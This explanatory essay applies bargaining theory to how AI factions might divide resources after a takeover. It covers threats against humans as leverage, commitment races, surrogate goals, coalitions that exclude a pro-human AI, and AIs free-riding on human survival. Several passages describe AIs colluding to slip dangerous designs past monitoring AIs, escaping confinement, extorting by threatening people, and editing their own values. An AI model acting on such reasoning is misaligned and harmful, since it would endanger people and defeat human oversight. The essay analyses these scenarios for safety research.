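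A low exponent can shrink the pro-human faction's share. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that dropping the symmetry condition and keeping the rest allows each party's gain to have its own exponent. The pro-human faction's exponent is its bargaining power, α, and the others have 1 − α.

### Shares for linear and satiable factions

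If both sides have linear values, they choose *x* to maximise

(x − d_h)^α × (1 − x − d_o)^(1 − α).

At the maximum, α/(x − d_h) = (1 − α)/(1 − x − d_o), which rearranges to

x = d_h + α(1 − d_h − d_o).

Each side gets its fallback plus a share of the surplus. In a weighted sum, a linear faction with 49% of the weight could get no stars, but here any positive α secures a share. If both fallbacks are zero, *x* equals α, the mix that the value handshake was supposed to produce.

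Now suppose that the pro-human faction wants only to keep existing humans alive, and that this takes a share *c* of all resources. Without a deal, everyone dies, so its fallback is zero. Up to *c*, the linear formula still holds and gives α(1 − d_o). Any more would be useless to the faction and would leave the others with less, so the parties stop there. The faction gets whichever is smaller:

x = min(c, α(1 − d_o)).

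Let *c* be a billionth, as on Greenblatt's figures, and let α be a thousandth.

| What the others lose without a deal | A thousandth of that | What the pro-human faction gets |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth (d_o = 0.9) | One ten-thousandth | All it needs |
| A millionth | A billionth | Exactly what it needs |
| A ten-millionth | A ten-billionth | A tenth of what it needs |
| Nothing (d_o = 1) | Nothing | Nothing |

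Nash allowed the parties to agree on lotteries. If survival is all or nothing, so that a tenth of a shelter would help no one, they would agree on a 10% chance of sparing everyone. The arithmetic is the same because a 10% chance of giving up a billionth of the resources is an average loss of a ten-billionth.

This result is grim because the others could spare humans for certain and still be better off than without a deal. The deal saves them a ten-millionth, and sparing humans would use up only 1% of that. But a faction with an α of a thousandth can claim only 0.1% of the saving, a tenth of what is needed, so humans die nine times out of ten.

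The faction's own fallback hardly helps. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving humans after the talks failed, the 10% would rise to about 10.1%. The amount the others stand to lose matters far more, and with these numbers it must be at least a millionth (*c* divided by α) for humans to be safe.

### Equal fractions of the best hope

Many theorists dislike Nash's last condition. A deal that nobody was going to choose might still affect how much a party can reasonably expect, so removing it might change the bargain. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces this condition with the requirement that if new possibilities open up and the best that one party could hope for stays the same, the other party must not end up worse off.

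Again, only one rule fits. The parties choose the efficient deal that takes each of them the same fraction of the way from its fallback to its best hope. A party's best hope is the most it could get from a deal the other would still accept.

Suppose the others would lose a ten-millionth, or 100 billionths, without a deal. The pro-human faction's best outcome is certain human survival, and the others' is to keep everything. If humans survive with probability *s*, the others give up *s* of the 100 billionths they could gain from a deal, so they get a fraction 1 − s/100 of their largest possible gain. The two sides get equal fractions of their best outcomes when *s* = 1 − s/100, which gives a survival chance of about 99%.

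The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does far better than Nash's 10% because it treats both parties alike, which removes the α of a thousandth, and not because of the new condition. Nash's original rule also treats them alike, with an α of one half, and would spare humans for certain. Kıbrıs mentions asymmetric versions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and a weak faction could do badly under those. So the choice between the two rules matters much less than whether a pro-human faction would have so little bargaining power.

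### Patience as bargaining power

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model explains where α comes from, which neither rule does, by describing the haggling itself. Two players take turns proposing how to split a prize. The player who hears a proposal can accept it or wait a round and make a counter-offer, but waiting makes the prize worth less to both. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) covers the model and many variations on it.

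Suppose that each player values a prize next round at 90% of the same prize now. If a proposer can keep a share *y*, the responder could refuse and keep *y* one round later, which is worth 0.9*y* today. The proposer therefore offers 0.9*y*, just enough for the responder to accept at once, and keeps *y* = 1 − 0.9*y*, or about 52.6%. This is the only possible result as long as neither player believes threats that the other would have no reason to carry out. *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (Schweighofer‐Kodritsch, 2018) shows that the result is also unique and efficient for players with a bias towards the present, who are especially impatient about immediate delays.

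The advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter. If the pro-human faction discounts the future at a rate r_h and the others at r_o, its share approaches

α = r_o/(r_h + r_o).

A faction twice as impatient as its rival gets a third of the resources. For its share α to be only a thousandth, it would have to be 999 times as impatient. This could happen if it cares about people who are ageing during the talks, while its rival cares about the state of the galaxies in a billion years. Discount rates of 5% a year for the faction and 0.005% for its rival would be enough.

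Patience in the others therefore has two opposite effects on humans. More patient others lose less by sparing humans, since a delay of *T* years loses them a fraction of about r_o × T, but they also bargain harder. If discounting accounts for nearly all of the loss from sparing humans, the two effects almost cancel, because *c* divided by α is (r_h + r_o) × T. For a one-month delay and a pro-human faction that discounts at 5% a year, humans would be safe only if the others stood to lose at least about 0.4% without a deal, and making the others still more patient would barely change that figure.

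Besides impatience, the risk that an outside event will end the talks gives each side a reason to settle. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that each side's bargaining power is then proportional to 1/(λ + *r*), where λ is the rate of such collapses and *r* is that side's discount rate. With the same discount rates as before, a 1% annual risk of collapse raises the pro-human faction's α from 0.1% to about 14%. As the risk grows, the two sides' bargaining power approaches equality. A 5% annual discount rate would matter little to AIs that could finish their talks in seconds, so the risk of collapse might matter more to them.

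In these models, a faction doesn't get a small α just because it has few resources, but in other models weakness does reduce its share. In one by Sákovics and co-authors, the parties reach a series of partial agreements, each reflecting how a direct conflict between them would turn out. Bargaining power also depends on the procedure. If only one side can make offers, it has all the power. A dominant AI that could bind itself to a final offer would leave the pro-human faction with an α of zero, though the economist Thomas Schelling doubted that real bargainers can often bind themselves this way.

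### The effect of caution

A party that dislikes gambles will accept less to avoid the chance of ending up with nothing. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the EU wants a low one. If both have linear utility, they settle on a half. If the country's utility is the square root of the tariff, it gets only a third under Nash's rule and 0.38 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under either rule, a party does better when its opponent is more averse to risk.

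This shrinks the share of a satiable value, which gains so little beyond a small amount that it would never gamble that amount for more. Mohseni's formula for the human payoff, 1 − e^(−sx), can be used to calculate the effect. Suppose *s* is a billion, α is a thousandth, and the others would lose a tenth without a deal. A linear faction would get a ten-thousandth of all resources, while the satiable one would get about 12 billionths, almost 9,000 times less. But those 12 billionths provide 99.999% of the benefit that humans could ever get, so the faction loses almost nothing it could use. The loss matters more to a faction that wants to fill galaxies. If its utility grows with the square root of its resources, it gets about half of what a linear faction would, and it could have used the other half.

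Caution does not offer the same reassurance if the surplus is tiny. If the others would lose only a ten-millionth, Mohseni's formula gives humans about 9% of the possible benefit, close to the 10% chance in the all-or-nothing case.

The classic result that caution weakens a bargainer also has limits. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, prove that one bargainer can be more cautious than another about almost every gamble and still be tougher against every opponent. Under Nash's rule, a bargainer is weakened by fear of gambles that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad, but not by caution about gambles between good outcomes. A faction whose fallback is human extinction has more reason to fear breakdown than anything else.

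Caution can even help a party when the deal is a lottery that might leave it worse off than no deal. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that a more cautious party can then get better terms, because the others have to offer it more to accept the risk. A pro-human faction with a fallback of zero can't benefit this way, since nothing in this model is worse than zero. But if it could keep some people safe in a bunker without a deal, the others would have to improve their terms to get it to accept a lottery over everyone's lives.

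### Where a fallback comes from

The most obvious fallback is war. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of war from political science, in which each side's fallback is its chance of winning multiplied by whatever the fighting leaves intact. Goldstein is concerned with war between AIs and humanity, but the arithmetic works equally well for two AIs. If a linear pro-human faction would win with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *D* of everything, the share formula becomes

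x = p(1 − D) + αD.

Suppose the faction has one chance in a thousand of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. If its bargaining power α is also a thousandth, it gets a thousandth of the universe. If α is one half, it gets about 10%. The more destructive the war would be, the less the faction's share depends on its chance of winning and the more it depends on its bargaining power.

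That only helps if fighting the faction would be destructive. Goldstein excludes cases in which one side is dramatically stronger, because that side then loses almost nothing by fighting, like people who step on ant-hills. The others' fallback is then close to 1, and the pro-human faction gets close to nothing.

Control of useful things is another source of bargaining power. Goldstein imagines AI workers first striking against the companies that employ them, then pooling money through digital banks and cryptocurrencies, and perhaps eventually forming large corporations. A pro-human AI that ran power stations or chip factories could keep using them for its own purposes if talks failed. It could also stop working for the others, which would lower their fallback.

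But a strike may achieve very little if the others can train a replacement, because they then lose only time, which is also most of what they lose by sparing humans. If the loss grows in proportion to the delay, a strike has to delay the others 1/α times as long as sparing humans would. If α is a thousandth and sparing humans means a one-month pause to build shelters, the strike has to delay them by a thousand months, or about 83 years. Because losses from delay build up slowly over billions of years, the others lose little by waiting, whether to spare humans or to sit out a strike. The faction would do better to control something that the others could never replace.

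A fallback's effect also depends on whether it describes what happens during the talks or after someone walks out. In wage negotiations, the income that workers and employers have during a strike affects the wage they agree on, but a job offer from elsewhere usually doesn't. If the workers would get more by staying, the employer can ignore a threat to leave. According to Binmore and colleagues, an exit option matters only when it is better than the deal a party would have got anyway. The party then gets exactly what the exit option is worth.

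This can raise the humans' chance of survival from 10% to certainty. Suppose that both factions run on shared hardware and each can block the other from using it, so neither gets anything while the talks continue. The others could walk out, fight and end up with all but a ten-millionth of everything. If we ignore that option, the surplus is the whole universe, and an α of a thousandth easily secures the billionth that humans need. The others keep all but a billionth, which is more than they would get by fighting, so their threat to walk out is not credible and humans survive. If the others already control nearly everything while the talks continue, they have no reason to hurry, and the humans' chance is 10% again.

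The distinction is not completely secure. If a player can make an offer and then leave as soon as the other refuses it, a threat to leave works in some equilibria but not in others. Binmore and colleagues also note, with some concern, that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a similar model. All these fallbacks also rest on the assumption that no faction deliberately worsens another's fallback to get better terms.

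### Private information

So far, we have assumed that both sides know everything relevant, including who would win a war. If they disagree about that, there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose both have linear values and each is optimistic about its chances. They will fight if their estimates of the same side's chance of winning differ by more than D/(1 − D), where D is the fraction of resources that war would destroy. The less destructive the war, the less disagreement it takes to start one. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, the gap has to exceed 25 percentage points. If it would destroy only 1%, a gap of just over one point is enough.

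Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between AIs and humans. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory, nobody has fought a war of this kind before, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Two AIs might analyse evidence more similarly than an AI and a human would, but they would have no track record to consult either. They would also have the usual incentive to bluff, since looking stronger gets better terms.

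The parties might lie about their values too. Kıbrıs reports that under Nash's rule, each party does best by claiming to be as unafraid of risk as it plausibly can. A satiable pro-human faction has less to gain from this than most, because even if claiming linear values won it a ten-thousandth of the universe instead of a billionth, it would have no use for the extra resources.

Overconfidence is also less dangerous in a faction that is easy to satisfy. If the others guarantee that humans will survive, the faction has no reason to refuse, however highly it rates its chances in a war. If they offer a 10% chance of survival, it will refuse whenever it thinks humans have a better chance without a deal.

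The others might still offer 10% when the faction could get more. Suppose they would really lose a tenth of everything without a deal but claim they would lose only a ten-millionth. If the faction believes them, the others save nine tenths of a billionth. If it doesn't and the talks collapse, they lose a tenth. The bluff is worth trying only if the risk of collapse is below about one in a hundred million. But if they would really lose just a millionth, the same bluff is worth trying at a risk of almost one in a thousand. An honest offer would have spared humans in both cases, but the others have far more reason to bluff in the second.

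## Threats against humans as leverage

A rival can hurt an AI that cares about humans by hurting humans. Threatening to poison Earth's atmosphere would get nothing out of an AI that wants only paperclips, but an AI that wants people to live might give up a lot to prevent the poisoning. In the earlier sections, a faction's fallback was whatever it would have left after a war, a strike or a walkout. A rival can also make that fallback worse just to get better terms.

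### Nash's game with threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to cover threats. The game runs as follows:

1. Each side chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no deal.
2. Each side learns what the other has threatened.
3. Each side demands a certain payoff.
4. If some deal meets both demands, both sides get what they demanded. If not, both must carry out their threats.

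The two threats determine what each side gets if they fail to agree, and the sides then reach the ordinary Nash bargain from that fallback. Each side knows this in advance, so it picks the threat that leads to the best bargain for itself, even if carrying out that threat would be painful.

Suppose that two AIs with linear values and equal bargaining power control the whole universe. A pro-human AI has 10% of it and its rival has 90%. Without threats they have nothing to bargain over, and each keeps what it has. Now suppose the rival gets a weapon that could injure people on Earth. Firing it would use up 0.1% of the universe, and the pro-human AI would give up 5% of the universe to prevent the injuries. If the rival threatens to fire unless they reach a deal, failing to agree would leave the rival with 89.9% and the pro-human AI with the equivalent of 5%. A deal avoids this combined loss of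 5.1%, and they split the savings equally. The rival ends up with 92.45% and the pro-human AI with 7.55%. Nobody on Earth is hurt, but the pro-human AI has lost almost a quarter of its resources.

If the smaller AI hadn't cared about humans, the threat would have backfired. Only the rival would have lost anything by firing the weapon, so under the same rule it would have had to give up 0.05% of the universe to avoid carrying out its threat.

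The pro-human AI can make threats too. If it could destroy factories worth 2% of the universe to the rival, at a cost to itself of 0.5%, its final share would rise from 7.55% to 8.3%. With equal bargaining power, the earlier share formula becomes

x = ½(1 + d_h − d_o).

The bargain depends only on the gap between the pro-human side's fallback, d_h, and its rival's, d_o, so each side will choose even a threat that hurts itself, as long as the threat hurts the other side more.

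A faction with little bargaining power is much easier to extort. If its bargaining power α is a thousandth, each unit of threatened harm to humans gains the rival 0.999 units, while each unit the rival would lose by carrying out the threat reduces its final share by only 0.001. The rival could therefore profit from threatening something that would hurt itself 900 times as much as it would hurt the pro-human faction.

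Threats can affect the terms of a merger in the same way. In an online forum discussion, one participant considered whether a human-friendly AI should shut down a paperclip maximiser or merge with it. The participant suggested that if shutting it down would destroy an amount *X* of resources, the friendly AI should merge and spend *X*/2 on paperclips. Another objected that this would reward the paperclip maximiser for making *X* bigger, and so lead to an arms race. The first replied that the AIs would not need an arms race, because they could predict its result and write that into the merger. If the paperclip maximiser had a button that could destroy half of the other side's utility, the merged AI would give paperclips a higher priority.

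If each side would otherwise have half the universe, that button raises the paperclip share to 62.5% under Nash's formula, even if no one presses it. The reply shows how AIs might avoid wasting resources on weapons, but the pro-human side still gets a smaller share because of weapons the other side could have built.

### Refusing to pay

In Nash's game, both sides have to carry out their threats if the bargaining fails. Without that requirement, a rival whose threat had failed would gain nothing by using 0.1% of the universe to hurt people, so the threat is believable only if the rival can commit itself in advance, perhaps by rewriting its own code, or wants a reputation for following through.

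One possible defence is for the pro-human AI never to give in to threats against humans. If everyone knows it won't give in, making those threats is a waste of effort. Many people who think about advanced AI expect capable agents to adopt a policy like this, so they expect extortion to be rare.

A policy of refusing threats has to distinguish them from ordinary trade. An AI that would clear Earth for industry even if the pro-human faction didn't exist isn't making a threat when it asks for compensation to stop. A faction that refused this trade would let humans die without deterring anyone. But a rival that builds a weapon only because it expects a concession is making a threat, and it might not have built the weapon if it had expected the faction to refuse.

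Refusal also has to be extremely reliable when humans are easy to hurt. Suppose the rival demands 2.5% of the universe and will have to use up 0.1% to fire the weapon if the pro-human AI refuses. The threat is worth making if the chance that the pro-human AI gives in is above about 4%.

Yudkowsky has proposed a softer policy, which is to accept unfair offers just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. Someone who thinks an even split is fair and is offered 40% should accept slightly less than five times in six. The other side then expects a little under half, so it would have done better to offer an even split. For the weapon, the same rule means giving in less than 4% of the time. This works well if the rival knows the policy and responds to it. If the rival makes the threat anyway, there is a 96% chance that people get hurt.

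### Commitments that collide

A rival might make the threat anyway because it committed itself before it knew the pro-human AI's policy. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats however those threats came about. Two such agents race to commit first, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

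An agent loses this race by learning about the other's commitment before making its own, not by committing later. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early and avoid learning too much, even though both would do better if they thought for longer first.

*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up at war. In the earlier example with a ten-millionth of everything at stake, the symmetric versions of the two rules gave humans survival chances only about one percentage point apart, yet two AIs bound to those rules could fight over that difference.

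Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence might not avoid this, because the pressure to commit early could lead AIs to bind themselves before they are wise enough to do it well. He also thinks that AIs could make more drastic commitments than people can, because they could alter their own code. By comparison, a friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he describes his claims as weakly held.

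Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, has answered several arguments for expecting AIs to avoid this trap. One is that war leaves everyone worse off than some available deal, so rational agents won't fight. He replies that an agent has to choose its demand before it knows how the other will respond, so an aggressive demand can be the best bet even if it sometimes leads to a war that both sides regret.

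Another argument, that AIs will simply commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones, assumes that the other side will adapt its policy to theirs. The other side may also have refused to adapt, because adapting makes an agent exploitable. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee agreement either, because the best way to bargain depends on which opponents an AI expects to meet, and two AIs may have learned from very different ones.

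Some researchers hope that *updateless* agents would escape the race to commit first. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it received its current information, so it doesn't need to rush into commitments. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments. But two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are still in a game of Chicken in which neither will swerve. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, since more opponents will accept fair demands than aggressive ones, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

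Threats against humans matter even if they are rarely carried out. A pro-human AI that refuses every threat may do better on average than one that gives in, but people suffer whenever it refuses a rival that has already committed to carrying out its threat.

### Giving the rival something else to threaten

A pro-human AI could try to make failed threats harmless instead of trying to prevent every threat. It could adopt a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal added to its values so that rivals will threaten that instead of what it originally cared about. For example, it might modify itself to care as much about a worthless satellite as it does about the people a rival could injure. If the rival threatens the satellite and the bargaining fails, the rival destroys the satellite and nobody gets hurt.

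The rival needs a reason to threaten the satellite instead of humans. If it loses nothing by destroying the satellite, its fallback is 90% instead of 89.9%, and it gets 92.5% of the universe under Nash's rule instead of 92.45%. The pro-human AI gives up an extra 0.05% of the universe to move the danger away from humans. It still loses a quarter of its resources, because a surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion.

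The hard part is making the new goal convincing. The pro-human AI has to give in to threats against the satellite as readily as it would have to threats against people. If the rival suspects that the AI secretly considers the satellite worthless, it will go back to threatening people. It might also threaten both. A surrogate goal also doesn't help against a faction that wants humans to suffer for its own reasons, or one that would kill them as a by-product of industry.

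Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed. The parties change the rules under which their representatives bargain so that everyone does at least as well as under the old rules, however the bargaining would have turned out. They don't have to agree on what is fair. For example, two AIs could agree that if their demands conflict, they will work out who would have won a war and divide the resources accordingly instead of fighting.

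The guarantee fails if the new rules change what the parties demand. DiGiovanni imagines a human-friendly AI facing a paperclip maximiser that expects the friendly AI to back down from a fight. If a procedure replaced fighting with something milder, the friendly AI would have less to fear and might demand more. The paperclip maximiser foresees this and refuses to take part. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demands, but the paperclip maximiser would have to verify what the friendly AI would have demanded under rules that were never in force. That may be much harder than checking an ordinary promise.

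### Bargaining rules that ignore threats

Another approach is to change the bargaining rule so that players don't get better terms by being able to hurt others. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* starts from the CoCo value, a rule for games in which players can pay each other. The rule calculates what each player gets from a hypothetical game in which the players split into two coalitions, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's. As in Nash's game, a coalition gains from any threat that hurts its opponents more than itself. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* also extends threats to many players, and every possible group chooses a joint threat.

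The LessWrong author Diffractor proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value as a replacement. With two players, one is assumed to move first and to expect the other to respond by doing what is best for itself. The first player can then give the second just enough to get it to do whatever maximises their combined payoff, and keep the rest. The ROSE value is the average of the results with each player going first.

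Suppose the rival goes first in the weapon example. If it doesn't fire, the two AIs have 100% between them and the pro-human AI can secure 10% by itself, which leaves 90% for the rival. If it fires, the total drops to 94.9% and the pro-human AI can secure only 5%, which leaves 89.9%. The rival does better not to fire, because firing reduces the total by 5.1 points but reduces what it must leave for the pro-human AI by only 5. If the pro-human AI goes first, the rival can secure 90% and the pro-human AI again gets 10%. The pro-human AI therefore averages 10% across the two cases, the same as before anyone built a weapon.

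But this works only when the weapon does the same damage whatever the victim does. Suppose the rival builds a weapon that will injure people *unless* the pro-human AI hands over 5% of the universe. If the rival goes first, the pro-human AI can secure only 5%. The combined total is still 100% if the pro-human AI complies, so the rival gets 95%. In the other order, the pro-human AI keeps its 10%, so its average across the two orders is 7.5%, no better than under Nash's rule.

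The ROSE value limits the damage from very severe threats. If the device would cause harm that the pro-human AI would give up 50% of the universe to prevent, under Nash's rule it would hand over the entire 10% it owns. Under the ROSE value it would keep 5%, because the rival can't extract more than that 10% even when the rival goes first. Diffractor acknowledges that the ROSE value resists threats but isn't immune to them, and that it hasn't been derived from more basic facts about how agents behave.

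A symmetric rule, one that treats both sides alike, also protects humans only if the rival accepts it. An AI that expects to gain by threatening people has an incentive to reject any such rule, so DiGiovanni is unenthusiastic about the search for better ones.

### Whether a small faction is worth threatening

If an AI devoted entirely to humans controls a billionth of the universe, a rival can extort at most that billionth from it. If carrying out a failed threat would use up 0.1% of the universe, as with the weapon, the threat would be worth making only if the chance of refusal were below one in a million. Extorting such a small faction makes sense only if hurting humans uses almost no resources, or if the faction controls something more valuable than its resources, such as a veto over shared hardware.

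A large AI that cares only slightly about humans may be a better target for threats than a small faction devoted to them. Suppose the AI controls half the universe and would give up a millionth of its share to save humanity. A rival could demand up to half a millionth of the universe, 500 times as much as the small faction has.

There is also a limit to how much threats to kill people can extract. Suppose a pro-human faction owns a ten-thousandth of the universe and wants only to keep existing humans alive, which takes a billionth of the universe. To prevent a massacre, it might hand over 99.999% of what it has and lose nothing it values. It has no reason to hand over the rest, because humans would then die anyway. Threats of torture remove that limit because they make the result of refusing worse than extinction, so a faction that cares about suffering might surrender even the resources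 people need to survive.

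## Several AIs: coalitions, free riding and outside buyers

So far, each bargain has had two sides, and both had to agree to a deal. When there are three or more AIs, some of them can make a deal and leave the rest out. This is dangerous for humans if the only AI that cares about them is left out. But humans could also die even if every AI cares about them a little, because each may wait for the others to give up the resources needed to keep humans alive.

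### Who gets left out

Yudkowsky expects the AIs to leave humanity out of their deals. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humans. He argues that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the 20 to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Superintelligences can make deals by examining each other's code to check that everyone will comply. Humans can't reason reliably about such code, so they can't take part in these deals.

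For similar reasons, Yudkowsky doubts that people could stay safe by setting AIs to watch each other. Suppose one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. A checker that could verify this commitment would approve the design. He concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

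Soares has explained in more detail why humans make poor trading partners. Suppose people keep a paperclip maximiser locked in a computer and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They study its code, don't fully understand it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will pay. A quarter of the universe on average sounds better than anything they would get from the next AI, so they let it out. But they would have released a cheat just as readily, because it would have looked the same to them, and a cheat ends up with twice as many paperclips. The AI has a reason to pay only if people can tell whether it will and would otherwise have kept it locked up. Soares adds that people who understood an AI that well could probably build one that shared their values, and then they wouldn't need the deal. (He also thinks that a real superintelligence would just hack its way out.)

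Asking for less doesn't solve the problem. A single star system is only about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe, so an AI might hand one over if there were even a tiny chance that the humans really could have caught it cheating. But Soares thinks a superintelligence could rule out even that chance, since this takes only about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide.

This applies to human bargainers, but a pro-human AI can examine code as well as its rivals can, so they have no reason to exclude it on those grounds. They might still exclude it because they don't need it.

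Suppose three AIs with no interest in humans each have 30% of the world's military strength and a pro-human AI has the other 10%. Any group that is strong enough can seize everything and divide it among its members. The pro-human AI's share depends on how much strength a group needs to do this.

| Strength needed to seize everything | Smallest winning groups | Position of the pro-human AI |
|---|---|---|
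| More than 50% | Any two of the larger AIs | Nobody needs it |
| More than 60% | Any three of the four AIs | As useful as a larger AI |
| More than 90% | All four AIs | It has a veto |

If a group needs just over half the total strength to win, adding the pro-human AI never turns a losing group into a winning one. A winning group that had promised it a share could drop it, still win, and divide that share among the remaining members, so the pro-human AI gets nothing. Asking for only a billionth of the universe wouldn't help, because the others would gain nothing by giving it even that much.

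If it takes more than 60%, two of the larger AIs need a third partner, and the pro-human AI is as useful to them as the remaining large one. The large AI would probably want about a third of the universe, while an AI that wants only to keep existing humans alive would join for a billionth. Any coalition that needs another member should therefore prefer one that is easily satisfied.

If a group needs more than 90% to win, no group can win without the pro-human AI, and its veto should easily get it a billionth of the universe unless its bargaining power is minuscule. The veto would be worth even more if no other AI had one. If the pro-human AI then needed just one partner, the three larger AIs would bid against each other to be that partner, and the pro-human AI could keep almost everything.

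Its strength is the same 10% in every row of the table. A veto might come from controlling shared hardware, or anything else the others need and can't replace. The game also assumes that winners can take everything from losers without damaging any of it. If an excluded AI could destroy a thousandth of the universe before it lost, the others would do better to give it the billionth.

### One generous AI or twenty slightly caring ones

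If the winners leave out the pro-human AI, humans have to rely on how much the winners themselves care about them. So how care is distributed among the AIs matters, as well as the total amount.

Suppose that 20 AIs each hold a twentieth of all resources. One of them would spend a millionth of its resources on keeping humans alive, and the other 19 don't care. The generous AI is willing to spend

1/20 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁸

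of the total. If the cost of sparing humans is a billionth, this is 50 times what is needed. The AI can compensate the other 19 for slowing down and still have 98% of its budget left. But if those 19 form a coalition and seize its resources, the budget falls to zero.

Now suppose that all 20 care, and that each values human survival as much as 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. None of them would pay the whole cost alone, because it would be giving up ten times what human survival is worth to it. But together they value human survival at

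20 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹,

or twice what it costs. If they share the cost equally, each gives up 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total and gets something it values at twice that.

The 20 slightly caring AIs would spend only a twenty-fifth as much on humans as the single generous one would, but their care is harder to exclude. If any 11 of them seized control from the other nine, they would still value human survival at 1.1 billionths, which is enough to keep humans alive, though a winning group of only nine would not value it enough.

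That calculation assumes that each AI's caring is absolute. If the caring is relative, meaning each AI would give up two billionths of whatever it holds, then even one AI that seized everything would spare humans. Humans would then be safer with a single ruler than with 20 AIs that can't reach an agreement.

### Human survival as a public good

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it, as with street lighting. Christiano calls something a *moral public good* if many people want it to exist for moral reasons but none of them wants it enough to pay for it alone.

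*Moral public goods* describes a kingdom where a thousand nobles have 90% of the income and a million peasants have the rest. Each noble cares about as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. A coin does a peasant about 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving the coin away is worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. But if all the nobles pay a tax, the peasants get a thousand coins for every coin he pays. That is worth ten times as much to him as keeping his coin, so he supports the tax even though he won't donate on his own.

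The 20 slightly caring AIs are in the same position as the nobles. Christiano's list of ways a takeover might kill people includes AIs "caring a bit but failing to coordinate to avoid killing humans".

A shared value can also gain far more than bare survival. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, considers a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person would most like to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, but also values civilisations of flourishing people a thousandth as much. If they act separately, each creates only simulations. If they all agree to create flourishing people instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for everyone than acting separately.

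In general, suppose that *N* parties have equal resources and linear values, and that each values the shared good at a fraction *m* of its own private good. They all gain from switching to the shared good if

N × m > 1.

A weighted-sum merger with equal weights follows the same rule, because the sum counts a galaxy of flourishing people once for every party and a galaxy of simulations for only one. In the earlier example, a linear pro-human value got no stars when a single faction held it with 49% of the weight. But if 20 factions all hold that value, it gets every star, even if each faction cares only 6% as much about flourishing people as about its own projects.

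Such an agreement may be hard to make, however, because each party would prefer that the others contribute while it carries on as before. One possible solution is an *assurance contract*, which binds those who sign it only if enough parties sign. If all 20 AIs must sign, each slightly caring AI has a good reason to do so, because humans will die if it doesn't. But a single mistake or irrational refusal ruins the deal. If only 18 must sign, the contract can survive two refusals, but each AI may then hope that 18 others will sign without it.

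Forethought modelled this for parties who decide simultaneously, without knowing what the others will do. Suppose the 20 AIs decide this way, and each signatory to a successful contract contributes an eighteenth of the resources needed to spare humans, with any surplus wasted. In the equilibrium where all the AIs behave alike, each signs with a probability of about 85%, and the contract succeeds only about 39% of the time. Otherwise humans die, even though every AI would have been better off with the deal.

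Large groups can do far worse. In one of Forethought's examples, 100 million people are each asked to pay $1 under a contract that would give each of them a benefit they value at $900. The contract has about a 0.001% chance of success.

Twenty AIs that can talk to each other should do better than this. They would first have to agree which two can avoid contributing. Each of the other 18 would then have a reason to sign, because it would know that the deal fails without its signature and would rather contribute than lose the deal.

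Forethought worries that advanced technology might allow a subtler kind of free riding. An AI could edit out its own care for humans before anyone draws up the contract. The organisers would then leave it out, because it would predictably refuse to contribute, and humans would survive, as it originally wanted, without its help. Nine of the 20 AIs could do this, and the remaining 11 would still find humans worth sparing. But every AI would like to be one of the nine, and if too many edit themselves, nobody will contribute.

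The organisers could respond by committing to a contract that must include every AI that ever cared about humans. An AI that had edited itself would then refuse to sign and ruin the deal, so its original values give it a reason not to edit itself. But this works only if the organisers commit before the AIs edit themselves, which sets off another commitment race. Forethought suspects that the problem may have no voluntary solution and would rather rely on a government that can tax people. *Moral public goods* also treats coercion as essential to how states fund such goods. This suggests that 20 AIs might need a common authority to spare humans reliably, even if all 20 would like to.

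### Hold-outs

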